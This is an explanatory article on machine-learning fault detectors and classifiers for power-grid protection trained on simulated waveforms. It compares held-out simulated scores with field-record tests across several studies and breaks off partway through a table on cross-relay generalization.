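# What grid fault classifiers show about simulation-trained AI in safety-critical use

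## Fault classifiers, simulated data and the two ways of testing them

A fault classifier is a model that uses voltage and current measurements from a power grid to determine whether there is a short circuit and, if so, what type. A fault detector determines only whether there is one. Researchers propose using both, often as neural networks, in protection, the automatic equipment that disconnects a damaged line before the damage spreads. Most of these models are trained on simulated waveforms, and their designers usually measure accuracy on more waveforms from the same simulation program. How far such a score justifies trusting a model on a real grid is an open question, as it is for robots, self-driving cars and medical-imaging systems that developers train or test in simulation. The grid is a good main case because its engineers have long had exact terms for the two ways protection can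 fail.

### Faults, relays and the price of an error

A transmission line carries alternating current on three conductors, called phases A, B and C. A fault is an unintended short circuit between phases, or between one or more phases and the ground (G), caused for example by a lightning strike or equipment failure. Engineers name faults by the conductors involved, so AG is phase A to ground and BC is phase B to phase C. There are ten types: three with one phase to ground, three with two phases, three with two phases and ground, and one with all three phases. The fault current can be many times the normal current and can quickly wreck equipment.

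A protective relay measures voltage and current at one point of the grid. When its logic finds a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to open and cut off the faulted section. According to *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), a primer from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), this must happen fast enough to limit damage to equipment and let the system return to a stable state. In practice the relay has tens of milliseconds. One cycle of a 50 Hz grid lasts 20 ms, and a relay typically bases its decision on 1 to 100 ms of signal. A relay may also wait a long time between faults, so a flaw in it can stay hidden until the next fault occurs.

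Protection engineers divide reliability into dependability, which is how reliably protection operates when there is a fault, and security, which is how reliably it refrains from operating when it should not. A missed trip is a failure of dependability, and a false trip is a failure of security.

A missed trip leaves the fault in place. On 7 April 2015, a lightning arrester failed at a substation in the Washington, D.C., area, and the local utility's protection did not isolate the resulting fault on a 230 kV line. *Washington, DC Area Low Voltage Disturbance* (Cummings, 2015) describes a severe and prolonged voltage sag and the loss of 532 MW of load, some of it because customers' equipment switched to backup supplies.

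A false trip can do more damage. On 25 February 2025, protection opened both circuits of a 500 kV line in Chile that was carrying about 1,800 MW, although neither the line nor the rest of the grid had a fault. The grid split into two islands. The southern island collapsed in about five seconds and the northern one in about four minutes, and Chile lost all 11,066 MW of its demand, according to the grid operator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025). The outage left 98% of the population without electricity, according to The Independent's *Electricity returns to most of Chile after a sweeping blackout*. The line's owner traced the trip to a function that compares the currents at the line's ends and that acted unexpectedly while its communication channel was resynchronizing. Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the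 2025 Chilean Blackout*, simulated the event and concluded that, even with the false trip, the country would probably have escaped total collapse if generators and emergency schemes had worked as the rules require.

Neither accident involved machine learning, but they suggest what could happen if a classifier controlling a breaker made the same errors.

### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

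A classifier at a single relay might take as input a 20 ms window, or one cycle, of three voltages and three currents. At 6,400 samples per second, each of the six signals contributes 128 values, so the model receives 768 numbers. It outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "phase A to ground".

Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues (2026), in *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset*, built almost exactly this. Their model, a small convolutional network (a neural network that slides short filters along the signal), used a coarser list of labels: one phase to ground, two phases, two phases to ground, and three phases. Using six signals from one relay, it correctly labelled 99.11% of 1,230 simulated faults that it had not trained on (11 errors). With signals from all eight relay locations in the simulated network, the computation took about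 half a millisecond on an ordinary processor once the 20 ms of signal had arrived.

The same kind of network scores very differently on a different task. When Abukhousa and colleagues used one to identify which of four line sections had the fault, accuracy was 65.12% with signals from one relay and 100% with signals from all eight locations. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing the task and the measurements used.

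It also matters which errors the figure includes. In an invented example, a detector examines 10,000 events, of which 100 are faults and the rest are harmless.

| | Model signals a fault | Model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present (100) | 95 correct trips | 5 missed trips |
| No fault (9,900) | 20 false trips | 9,880 correct non-trips |

Accuracy is the share of all events on which the model is right, here 99.75%. It flatters the model, since one that never signalled anything would still reach 99%. Recall is the share of faults that the model finds, 95 of 100, and it corresponds to dependability. The matching figure for security is the share of harmless events on which the model stays silent, 9,880 of 9,900, or 99.8%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 95 of 115, or 0.83. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

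F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.88 in this example. For a classifier with several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the plain average, which is called the macro-averaged F1.

F1 depends on how common faults are in the test set, a weakness that matters a good deal on the grid, where faults are rare. *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection* (Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99.9% of stored grid data reflects normal operation. If only one event in a thousand were a fault, the detector in the table, with the same recall and false-trip rate, would raise about two false alarms for every fault it correctly detected. Its F1 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.48, a drop that a test set with equal numbers of each class would not show.

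### Why the training data are simulated

Faults are rare and local, so years of recordings from one part of a grid may contain no examples of some fault types. Operators will not fill these gaps by short-circuiting a loaded transmission line several thousand times to cover every location and resistance.

Most of the recordings that exist are not shared. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, list the obstacles: confidentiality agreements, laws on critical infrastructure, and utilities that have neither the mandate nor the equipment to archive high-frequency data in usable form. Some recordings are also damaged because communication links fail and memory buffers overflow during the events of interest. Recorders store waveforms without labelling their cause, so an expert may have to combine several sources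 to establish what happened, which is slow and can introduce errors. A few collections of measured waveforms are public, including one from the French transmission operator RTE, but they lack the complete record of grid conditions that a simulation supplies.

A simulator removes all of these difficulties. Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation computes the instantaneous voltages and currents of a network, including fast transients, by solving the circuit's differential equations in very small time steps. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *PROTECT-90*, used it to produce 9,022 faults, from which Abukhousa and colleagues took their training and test cases. The simulated grid has three substations connected by two pairs of parallel 90 kV lines. For each fault, a script draws the settings at random within fixed bounds: line length (10 to 60 km), fault resistance (0.1 to 10 ohms),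 the loads, the strength of the neighbouring grids, and the location and time of the fault. The simulator lets the network settle for 0.1 s, then computes one second of operation in steps of 10 microseconds, during which the short circuit occurs, and saves the voltages and currents at eight relay locations. No one has to label the fault afterwards, because the script chose it. The script discards any draw for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution, and repeats the process until it has thousands of cases.

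Drawing the settings from such a wide range is called domain randomization. The hope is that a real grid will resemble one more variation on the training data, and Oelhaf and colleagues give this as one aim of their design. That resemblance remains a hypothesis, and more simulated cases cannot confirm it.

### Held-out cases and field records

Designers can test a model trained on such data in two ways. In a held-out test, they score the model on simulated cases that they set aside before training. In a field test, they score it on field records, which are measurements of real events on an operating grid. These records may be waveforms from relays and fault recorders, with thousands of samples per second, or the slower output of phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report synchronized voltage and current magnitudes and angles, typically 30 to 60 times a second. The simulation-to-field gap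 is the difference between a model's performance on simulated data and on field data.

A held-out test is a sound way to catch a model that has merely memorized its training examples, provided that the split is clean. Abukhousa and colleagues kept every simulated fault wholly in training, validation or test, because two windows cut from the same fault are nearly copies of each other. But the held-out faults come from the same simulator as the training faults, with settings drawn from the same distribution, so the score only estimates how often the model is right about faults simulated that way. A held-out fault at 6 ohms on a 35 km line sits among training faults with resistances and lengths on either side, and the model only has to interpolate. A real fault isn't drawn from that distribution, and physical equipment produces its waveform. Without some further argument that the simulator and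 the distribution of settings resemble the grid, the held-out score doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on real faults.

PROTECT-90's documentation is unusually full, so the differences between its simulations and a real grid are easy to list. Its fault resistances stop at 10 ohms, and Abukhousa and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about high-impedance faults, which draw so little current that ordinary overcurrent relays may not respond. It uses only one small network layout. The simulated relays receive the line's exact voltages and currents, whereas a real relay receives them through instrument transformers, which scale them down and can distort them, for example when a heavy fault current saturates the iron core of a current transformer. The windows in the one-cycle test begin at the exact instant of the fault, taken from the simulator's log, but a relay in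 service would have to detect that instant itself.

The largest omission concerns security, meaning that a protection system does not trip unnecessarily. All 9,022 episodes contain a fault, so a test on them can show whether the model confuses one fault type with another but not how often it would trip for a harmless event. Energizing a transformer or switching a line also produces a sudden surge or a distorted wave, and the protection system must not trip in response. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data but adds an eleventh label to the ten fault types, for windows in which no fault begins. With signals from all eight relay locations, its model reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.991. But the windows under the eleventh label come from the same fault episodes, and the test contains no harmless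 disturbances.

A designer can make the simulator harsher. Oelhaf and colleagues added noise, timing errors and a simplified form of current-transformer saturation, and found that a model's score on clean data did not determine how well it handled them. This is worth doing because it exposes weaknesses that the clean test misses, but it covers only imperfections that someone thought of and wrote down as equations. Porawagamage and colleagues raise a separate objection that would hold even for a perfect simulator. Operating conditions vary continuously and a test samples finitely many of them, so a score of 100% on the sample does not guarantee correct behaviour in between.

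Field records have none of these built-in assumptions, because the waveforms have passed through real transformers, wiring and recorders, and the records can include events that nobody would have thought to simulate. But they are few, they over-represent common faults, and their labels depend on later judgement. A field test on a handful of events can reveal a serious failure, but it leaves the true error rate very uncertain.

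### How common each kind of evidence is

The best count comes from a scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues. They searched two large databases for work published from 2020 to 2024, retrieved 603 records, screened the 548 that remained after removing duplicates and, with some additions by hand, kept 119 studies. Only 19 of these (16.0%) used any real-world data. The data were inaccessible for 82.5% of the studies, so outsiders could not check the results or try the models on anything else. Many studies reported near-perfect accuracy, mostly under conditions without noise, missing measurements or delays. In 23.5% of the studies, the only performance measure was a general statement of accuracy, so readers cannot distinguish missed trips from false ones.

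Even the 16.0% overstates how often anyone has measured the simulation-to-field gap. It includes models that were both trained and tested on measured data, as well as studies of transformer condition and other equipment problems that have little to do with line faults. Measuring the gap requires training a model on simulated data and testing it on field records. The review mentions this design only in passing, and its example uses recordings from a small direct-current microgrid. The supply of data has not changed much since. In 2026 Oelhaf and colleagues again used simulated faults, explaining that few public recordings have enough detail and labels to test a model reproducibly.

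## Grid event classifiers trained in simulation and tested on field records

Kezunovic, Vittal and colleagues (2024) measured the simulation-to-field gap for several kinds of grid event by training classifiers on simulated PMU data and testing them on PMU recordings from the United States and France. Their report, *Detection, Characterization, and Mitigation of Disruptive Events (DECODE)*, describes a project of the Power Systems Engineering Research Center, a consortium of US universities. The results ranged from good to worse than guessing, depending on the kind of event and what the test included.

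### Frequency events and a reversed ranking

A frequency event is a disturbance in the balance between generation and demand. When a large generator trips, the frequency of the whole grid falls over several seconds, and when a large load disconnects, it rises. To train classifiers for such events, Kezunovic and colleagues simulated a model of the western North American grid with 18,457 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. They used PSLF, a program that computes slower changes in voltage and frequency and leaves out the fast waveform detail of an EMT simulation. The simulations produced 21,362 ten-second cases: 5,430 of normal operation, 2,478 generator losses, 8,749 load losses and 4,705 line faults.

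The team used Prony's method to approximate each signal as a sum of growing or decaying oscillations, and gave the models the frequency, damping, amplitude and energy of the strongest ones instead of the raw signal. It tried five standard algorithms and tested the best three on field data: a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector machine (SVM). It trained all three only on simulated cases. A random forest gives the label predicted by the most decision trees. XGBoost adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. An SVM places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

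| Model | F1 on simulated data | F1 on US field data (89 events) | F1 on French field data (17 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SVM | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

XGBoost was clearly the best model in simulation and by far the worst on the US recordings. The project's F1 appears to be an average weighted by how often each label occurs. Random guessing among four labels should then score at least 0.25 on average. XGBoost scored 0.09, which suggests that it systematically mislabeled most events.

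On the US data, the three models ranked in the reverse of their simulation order, though the random forest and the SVM were only 0.01 apart in both tests. On the French data, the random forest came first, with XGBoost close behind. Three models are too few to support a general rule about rank agreement, which roboticists measure over larger sets of models. But a designer without field data has to choose a model by its simulated score, and here that would have meant choosing the model that ranked last on the US data. Kezunovic and colleagues picked XGBoost for further work because it led in simulation.

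The team did not investigate why XGBoost's performance fell the most. One plausible reason is that XGBoost repeatedly corrects its remaining errors, so it learns fine distinctions, some of which may exist only in the simulator. The simulated and field data differed in several ways. The simulated measurements came from buses within three connections of each disturbance, whereas real PMUs are sparse and often far from the disturbance. Each model took data from ten PMUs, and the team filled the gaps with zeros when an event had fewer. The French grid also runs at 50 Hz, and its PMUs report 50 times a second, while the simulation represented a 60 Hz grid at 30 reports a second.

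### How the field events got their labels

The field recordings had no labels for frequency events, so Kezunovic and colleagues wrote a rule to find them. It selects moments when the frequency changes by at least 0.49 Hz per second, a threshold they based on a standard for what small generators must tolerate without disconnecting. The fastest change must coincide with the highest or lowest frequency, the frequency must stay within 5 Hz of its nominal value, and the high and low must occur less than a minute apart. The rule found 89 events in two years of US data, and 5 and 12 in two French datasets.

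It may also explain part of the failure. During the event the team describes in most detail, most of the 19 PMUs that responded recorded a swing from about 59.94 to 60.06 Hz within two reports, or a fifteenth of a second. Losing a power station lowers the frequency over seconds, so a swing this fast looks more like the brief error that a fault or a switching operation causes in a PMU's frequency estimate. If many of the 89 events were like this one, a model could have correctly labelled them "line fault" and still been marked wrong. The team does not fully explain how it assigned the events to the four training classes. The low scores therefore reflect both how badly the models transferred and how poorly the rule's labels matched the simulator's, and nobody can now separate the two effects.

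After fine-tuning on field events, XGBoost scored an F1 of 1.0 on both the US and the French data. The model may simply have memorized the events, because the project lists the same field datasets under training and testing and describes no split between events used for tuning and events held back. Even with a clean split, the French score would be based on fewer than 17 events. The labels also come from a threshold on frequency and its rate of change, and the model's inputs derive partly from the same two signals, so matching the labels would be weaker evidence of the model's accuracy.

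A field test can also mislead by leaving out the dangerous cases, as the test of the project's oscillation classifiers did. An oscillation is a slow swing of power between parts of a grid, and the dangerous ones are poorly damped, meaning that they die out slowly or grow. Kezunovic and colleagues trained a neural network on the response of a simple equation with added noise. It labelled 7 of 10 French signals as well damped, and about 90% of the signals from two US events. A separate physical analysis also found that these events were well damped. Because the test included no poorly damped events, a model that always output "well damped" would have had a perfect score.

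### Line faults, with and without normal operation

The same project's line-fault classifiers transferred much better. For these, Kezunovic and colleagues used the EMT program PSCAD and a reference network that an IEEE committee had designed for testing relays. They simulated 400 faults, covering ten fault types at ten positions on each of four lines. The model's only input for each two-second window was the difference between the highest and lowest voltage on each of the three phases, averaged over the PMUs.

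| Training data | Test data | Normal operation included | F1 of the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | French set 1 | No | 0.91 |
| US field | French set 1 | No | 0.95 |
| Simulated and US field | French set 1 | No | 0.95 |
| Simulated and US field | Same sources as training | Yes | 0.98 |
| Simulated and US field | French set 1 | Yes | 0.77 |
| Simulated and US field | French set 2 | Yes | 0.35 |

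When every test window contained an event, training only on simulated faults gave a score of 0.91, slightly below the 0.95 from training on two years of US recordings. The difference is about one event if each of the 16 logged events in the first French dataset counts once. In a separate test, simulation-only models scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on the US recordings, depending on which simulated PMU supplied the training data.

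These are good results, with two qualifications. First, the scoring was not blind. Where a model's output disagreed with the French operator's log, the team inspected the voltage traces and decided for itself. The best model found five faults that the log had missed, which counts in its favour, but the team was not an independent judge because it already knew the model's answers. Second, the models were trained only on simulations, but field data influenced their design. The team had chosen the SVM and the two-second window in earlier work that drew on the US recordings. It had also merged each phase-to-phase fault with its grounded version, because it could not reliably tell them apart in the field.

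When the test included normal operation, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.77 with the same training sources, algorithm and French recordings. Kezunovic and colleagues attribute the drop to random disturbances and noise that the model may misclassify as events, which in protection terms is a loss of security. On the second French dataset, the SVM scored 0.35. A random forest did worse on both datasets, scoring 0.64 and 0.21.

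The model had trained on US field recordings as well as simulated faults, so the fall from 0.98 to 0.35 measures the effect of moving to another country's grid, with PMUs in different places and at different voltage levels. It does not measure the simulation-to-field gap, but it does show that training on field data from one grid does not guarantee performance on another.

The scores are also hard to convert into figures an operator could use. The first French dataset covers 40 minutes on each of seven days, or 8,400 two-second windows. The project does not state how many of these windows it scored, so readers cannot calculate the number of false alarms per day. The project describes the second dataset as labelled in one place and unlabelled in another, so it is unclear whether that dataset has reference labels at all.

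### Aligning the training data with the new grid

To recover the lost performance, Kezunovic and colleagues tried correlation alignment, or CORAL, a method that needs recordings from the new grid but no labels. It works on the covariance matrix of the features, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If C_S is the covariance of the training data and C_T that of the new grid, CORAL looks for a matrix A that minimizes

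‖AᵀC_S A − C_T‖²

where the double bars mean that the squares of all the entries are added up. Multiplying the training features by A gives them nearly the same spread and correlations as the features from the new grid. Suppose that the French PMUs sit farther from most faults, so that the recorded voltage drops vary only half as much. CORAL then shrinks the training drops to match, and the classifier learns its boundaries on the new scale.

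With CORAL, the SVM scored 0.93 on the first French dataset and 0.90 on the second. An alternative method that maps both sets of features into a smaller common space reached 0.78 and 0.86. The improvement is large, and it is more credible than the fine-tuned 1.0 because CORAL does not use the labels of the French recordings. However, the team describes no separate French data for estimating C_T, so the scores come from the same recordings used to adapt the model.

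In service, an operator would have to estimate the covariance C_T from past recordings. That estimate might not hold for the next fault, because C_T depends on the mix of events in those recordings as well as on the grid. The CORAL model also did not work well on other tasks, which used features designed for frequency events or oscillations.

### Simulated faults as a supplement to field records

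Most designers who have some field data would use it, so a more practical role for simulation is to fill the gaps. In 2022, Otudi, Dokic and colleagues tested this in *Line Faults Classification Using Machine Learning on Three Phase Voltages*. They used recordings from 38 PMUs in the western United States, part of the same US collection that the DECODE project later used for line faults. Two years of recordings contained 266 labelled faults, of which 194 involved one phase and ground, 58 involved two phases, and only 14 involved all three.

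The simulated faults came from a 14-bus network running on a real-time simulator that fed four physical PMUs and eight software ones. *Use of Machine Learning on PMU Data for Transmission System Fault Analysis* (2022), which describes related work with simulated faults, reports that the real grids that supplied the field data have between 5,000 and 70,000 buses. Otudi and colleagues added simulated cases until each of seven fault labels had 86 examples.

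Models trained on field faults alone had F1 scores of about 87%. Adding the simulated faults to the training data raised the SVM's F1 score to 98.58%, which the abstract mislabels as accuracy. The paper states that testing used only field data from 2017. This matters because simulated faults would be easy to classify and could have inflated the score. The recall figures support the paper's statement, since those for every model, with and without simulated training data, fit a test set of 145 faults. If the test set was that size, adding the simulated faults cut the SVM's errors from 13 to 2. A second abstract of the paper, listed by the US Department of Energy as *Line Faults Classification Using Machine Learning on Three Phase Voltages* (2022), reports a smaller gain, from between 89.7% and 92.5% to 97.7%.

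The labels are a bigger worry, because Otudi and colleagues used the model's inputs to help decide them. The inputs are six signs, each +1 or −1. Three record which phase of each pair had the larger voltage drop, and three compare the ratios of the differences between drops. The rule for a fault from phase A to ground, for example, requires that the voltage drop more on A than on B or C, and that the ratios meet two conditions. Where a rule like this determined the label, the classifier only had to learn the rule.

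The circularity is only partial. In some cases the utilities' event logs recorded the affected phases, and in others the researchers inspected voltage traces. They also report that the rule mislabelled most faults involving two or three phases, so it cannot have been the only source of labels. But single-phase faults, for which the rule worked well, make up nearly three quarters of the field data.

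The paper visually compares simulated and recorded faults. In the simulation, a fault between phases A and B starts from equal voltages and produces equal drops in both phases, but in the field example the voltages differ before the fault and the drops differ during it. A grounded AB fault has a deeper voltage drop than an ungrounded one in simulation, while in the recordings the two look much alike. PMUs cover fewer than 5% of the buses, so most faults are some distance from the nearest PMU, and noise and the natural imbalance between phases hide the difference. A classifier tested only on simulated faults could score perfectly on a distinction that field PMUs can barely detect.

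Otudi, Mohamed and colleagues (2023), in *Training Machine Learning Models with Simulated Data*, then trained SVMs on simulated data alone. They varied the number, voltage level and placement of the simulated PMUs, and tested the SVMs on one year of recordings from the same 38 western PMUs. The F1 score ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Adding field recordings to the training data raised the score to 0.94.

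The range is more informative than its upper end because a designer without field data would have no sure way to know whether a given setup would score near 0.78 or near 0.92. All of these models trained on faults from the same small simulated network. Otudi and colleagues also applied a model trained only on simulated data to recordings from 188 PMUs in the eastern United States, where it was 77% accurate. Most of the labels there do not identify the fault type, so some of the apparent errors may come from the labels rather than the model.

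All of this line-fault evidence comes from overlapping teams, and the US evidence comes largely from one collection of recordings. Their shared finding that simulated faults help is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from as many independent studies.

### A classifier that identified every fault

The most favourable result appears in a report by an IEEE working group on protection. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that used data from four PMUs on a 345 kV network in the southwestern United States to supervise relays, checking whether a fault had really occurred when a relay tripped.

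The researchers had 1,013 recordings of disturbances from 2007 to 2010, but the utility had logged the causes of only 84: 58 faults, 23 losses of generation and 3 line trips. Before any training, they used a clustering algorithm to sort all the recordings by similarity, without labels. None of the 19 resulting groups contained more than one kind of logged event. They then used engineering knowledge to infer what the unexplained groups were, such as the switching of loads or capacitors. To check these guesses, they simulated 20 examples of each disturbance on a model of the utility's network and clustered the simulated and real recordings together. This produced the same 19 groups, with no mixing between them.

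This team tested whether its simulated events resembled real ones before relying on them, a valuable step that most designers skip. The test had limits because engineers had to judge for themselves what many of the real recordings showed, but if the simulation had been badly wrong, its events would probably have formed their own groups.

The team then trained classifiers on 3,495 simulated events of seven types and tested them on 81 field events (58 faults and 23 losses of generation). According to Hu and colleagues, the classifier identified every fault because the faults had distinct signatures. Each decision took less than 0.4 ms. Measurement and communication would add an estimated 50 to 130 ms, which is fast enough to supervise a relay but too slow to replace one.

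This is evidence of transfer from simulation to the field, but it covers dependability better than security. The classifier missed none of the 58 faults, which is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of about 5%. The only non-faults in the field test were 23 generation losses, which look nothing like faults. Harmless events more relevant to security, such as load and capacitor switching, had no confirmed field examples and were tested only in simulation. The utility had noticed and logged all 81 field events, which may have been clearer than the 929 it had not. The team also used these 81 events to compare several ways of extracting features, so the winning method's score is probably a little optimistic.

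### Why some signatures survive the move to the field

In a short circuit, current flows through a path of low impedance, and the voltage nearby collapses almost at once, then recovers when a breaker opens. Losing a generator affects voltage much less over most of the grid, but it lowers the frequency for several seconds, because the remaining machines slow as they give up stored energy to cover the shortfall. These patterns follow from circuit laws and the conservation of energy, and any good simulator reproduces them. Field records differ from simulated ones because of noise, unbalanced phases and slightly wrong line data, but these differences are rarely large enough to make one of these events look like the other. A classifier trained on simulated cases therefore still separates real ones.

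The same reasoning explains several of the failures. Grounded and ungrounded faults between the same two phases differ so little at a distant PMU that ordinary noise can exceed the difference. The frequency-event classifiers in the DECODE project relied on the damping and energy of individual oscillations. These depend on generator controls and on how loads respond to voltage, which are both hard to model accurately. Voltage drops averaged over many PMUs, a cruder feature, transferred better.

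Making a simulation more realistic does not help a classifier distinguish two events that have the same physical effect on the signals. In the simulated tests that Hu and colleagues describe, accuracy fell when all seven event types were included, and the classifier confused only two of them, losing a generator and switching on a load. Either event leaves the grid with more demand than generation, so voltage and frequency respond in the same way. The researchers had to add a separate calculation, based on the energy of the system, to tell the two events apart.

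The useful measure is therefore how far apart two classes are relative to the simulator's error. Held-out scores do not measure this, but comparing simulated and recorded examples of the same event can give a rough idea of it, as it did in the clustering check and for the paired AB faults.

### Two further comparisons with real data

Alaca, Ekti and colleagues (2024) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also tested simulation-trained networks on real signals. In *CNN-Based Phase Fault Classification in Real and Simulated Power Systems Data*, they used one convolutional network to detect faults and another to classify them by type. They report that this pair outperformed a single network on both simulated and real-world data. This is some evidence that a design choice made in simulation can remain the better one in the field, in contrast to the reversal among the frequency-event models. The abstract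 gives no number of field events and no scores, so it doesn't show how often either design would be right.

In a larger effort on a different task, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026, *GENCO*) trained a neural network on synthetic data to calculate a grid's steady state, meaning the voltages and power flows that result from a given pattern of generation and demand. They evaluated it on data from Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, whose network they reduced to about 1,200 nodes. Before this evaluation they fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of real data, so its success does not show how well synthetic training works alone. The real data were also cleaner than raw measurements, because they had already passed through the utility's state estimator, a program that reconciles measurements with a model of the network.

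Puech and colleagues write that there is no established measure of how similar synthetic operating conditions are to real ones, or of how well performance on synthetic benchmarks carries over to a real grid. As a partial substitute, they compared the entropy of the two kinds of data, which is high when values spread evenly over their possible range and low when they cluster. On 15,000 samples of each, the entropy of the synthetic data closely matched that of the real data, except that real demand for reactive power (the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no net work) was slightly more varied. Entropy measures only how varied the values are, so a simulator whose voltages clustered around the wrong value could have the same entropy as the real grid.

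## Relay fault detectors tested only in simulation

A designer who has no field recordings can still make a simulated test much more demanding. A research group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany did this in a series of studies. It used PROTECT-90, its set of 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double line, and later a larger collection of simulated grids. The group counted missed and false trips separately, removed measurements, and tested detectors on relays and grids they had not trained on. Some models with excellent scores did badly on these tests, even though every signal was still simulated.

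### Three detectors with almost the same score

Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues trained three fault detectors on PROTECT-90 in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026). Every 2.5 ms, each detector takes the latest 20 ms of voltages and currents from all eight relay locations and outputs a score for how likely a fault is. One is a gradient-boosted tree model, from the same family as XGBoost, which uses 304 hand-designed features such as the high-frequency energy of each signal. The simplest is logistic regression, which bases its score on a weighted sum of the same features. The third is a small convolutional network that works on the raw waveforms.

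A detector signals a fault when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more faults but causes more false trips. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fault windows found against the share of fault-free windows wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under this curve, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen fault-free one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All three detectors scored above 0.999.

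Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds that no protection engineer would use. Oelhaf and colleagues allowed false trips in at most one in 1,000 fault-free windows, so only the first thousandth of the curve is relevant. A detector that found no faults within this limit and every fault beyond it would still have an AUC-ROC of 0.999.

| Detector | AUC-ROC | Fault windows missed, budget 1 in 1,000 | Budget 1 in 10,000 | Budget 1 in 100,000 |
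|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 0.195% | 1.58% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 0.039% | 3.13% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 16.13% | 45.87% |

At the main budget of one in 1,000, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many fault windows as the boosted trees, although their AUC-ROC values differ by only 0.0007. Which detector looks best also depends on the budget. The network and the trees perform about the same at one in 1,000, the network is clearly better at one in 10,000, and the trees are better at one in 100,000. The comparison at one in 100,000 is unreliable, however, because its thresholds let through only zero to three false windows in each validation set.

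These percentages exclude the first window after a fault begins, which may contain very little of the fault. The trees missed 2.1% of these first windows, the network 10.8% and logistic regression 29.3%. A detector that misses the first window can still catch the fault, because it makes another decision 2.5 ms later. The trees and the network signalled every fault they were scored on within 40 ms, while logistic regression failed to do so for 0.23%. Logistic regression also withdrew its signal during 11.1% of the faults it had found, a serious flaw that detection speed does not measure.

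### From windows to episodes

Most false trips came just after a fault ended, which Oelhaf and colleagues link to leftover transients. In that period the three detectors wrongly flagged between 0.12% and 0.16% of windows. These low rates still matter because each one-second episode contains about 300 fault-free windows, and a single false trip is enough to disconnect a healthy line. After the fault, the trees raised at least one false signal in 11.3% of episodes, the network in 12.7% and logistic regression in 16.8%. A simple reference detector that responds only to imbalance between the phases did so in 19.1%. It also missed nearly all balanced three-phase faults, so it cannot represent a real relay, and the comparison does not show that machine learning beats conventional protection.

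Tightening the budget to one in 10,000 lowers the trees' share of episodes with a false signal after clearing from 11.3% to 1.6%, but raises their share of missed fault windows from 0.007% to 0.195%. The group suggests that a designer could also require several positive windows in a row before tripping, but did not test this.

These figures may not describe a real line accurately, because the simulation program ends a fault by removing the short circuit. On a real line, breakers end the fault by disconnecting the line, and the transients that follow may look different.

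The group set each threshold on validation episodes and then applied it to test episodes from the same simulated dataset. The false-trip rate on the test episodes still exceeded the budget in 17 of 60 runs, reaching as much as 1.9 times the budget. All three detectors missed the most windows in the quarter of the data with the highest fault resistance, and misses were therefore increasing towards the range above 10 ohms, where PROTECT-90 has no cases.

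### Missing measurements and continuous signals

An earlier study by the same group, *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025), used the same 9,022 faults to test how missing measurements affect a small neural network. Removing one phase cut the classifier's F1 from 0.99 to between 0.85 and 0.87, but removing all the currents, or all the voltages, made almost no difference. Estimates of a fault's position along the line were more sensitive to missing signals. Their average error rose from 7.8% of the line's length with all signals to 13.4% without voltages and 20.6% without currents.

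It is unclear whether the group retrained the network for each kind of loss. If it did, the results show which measurements a design needs, but not what happens when a sensor fails without warning and the deployed model has never seen such a signal.

In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Syed Afroz and colleagues (2025), a team at Georgia Tech, trained twelve models to recognize faults and cyber-attacks in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid. A random forest and a neural network both reached 99.88% accuracy on held-out samples. This test was easy because the training recording contained only one event of each type and the team split its samples at random, so the held-out samples came from the same events as the training samples. The team also ran models on a continuous signal, which was a harder test.

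The team then ran the models on a new six-second simulated signal and let them abstain when their confidence was below 60%. The neural network answered 98.8% of the time and the random forest only 48.7%, although both were almost always right when they answered. A relay that gives no answer half the time is of little use, and held-out accuracy did not reveal this problem. The network took about 60 ms per decision on average, more than the 50 ms limit Abukhousa and colleagues give for a relay. They conclude that offline accuracy alone does not reliably show that a model is ready for the field.

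### Moving a detector to another relay

A relay's measurements during a fault depend on where it is in the network. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector trained at one relay works at another, using a simulated 110 kV network. The network has three buses in a row, joined by pairs of parallel lines, with two relays at each end bus and four at the middle one.

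For each of the eight relays, the team trained a neural network to detect faults anywhere in the grid, using 50 ms windows of that relay's three voltages and three currents. They then tested each network at all eight relays without changing its threshold.

| | At its own relay | At another relay |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-free windows wrongly flagged (false-positive rate) | 0.088 | 0.341 |
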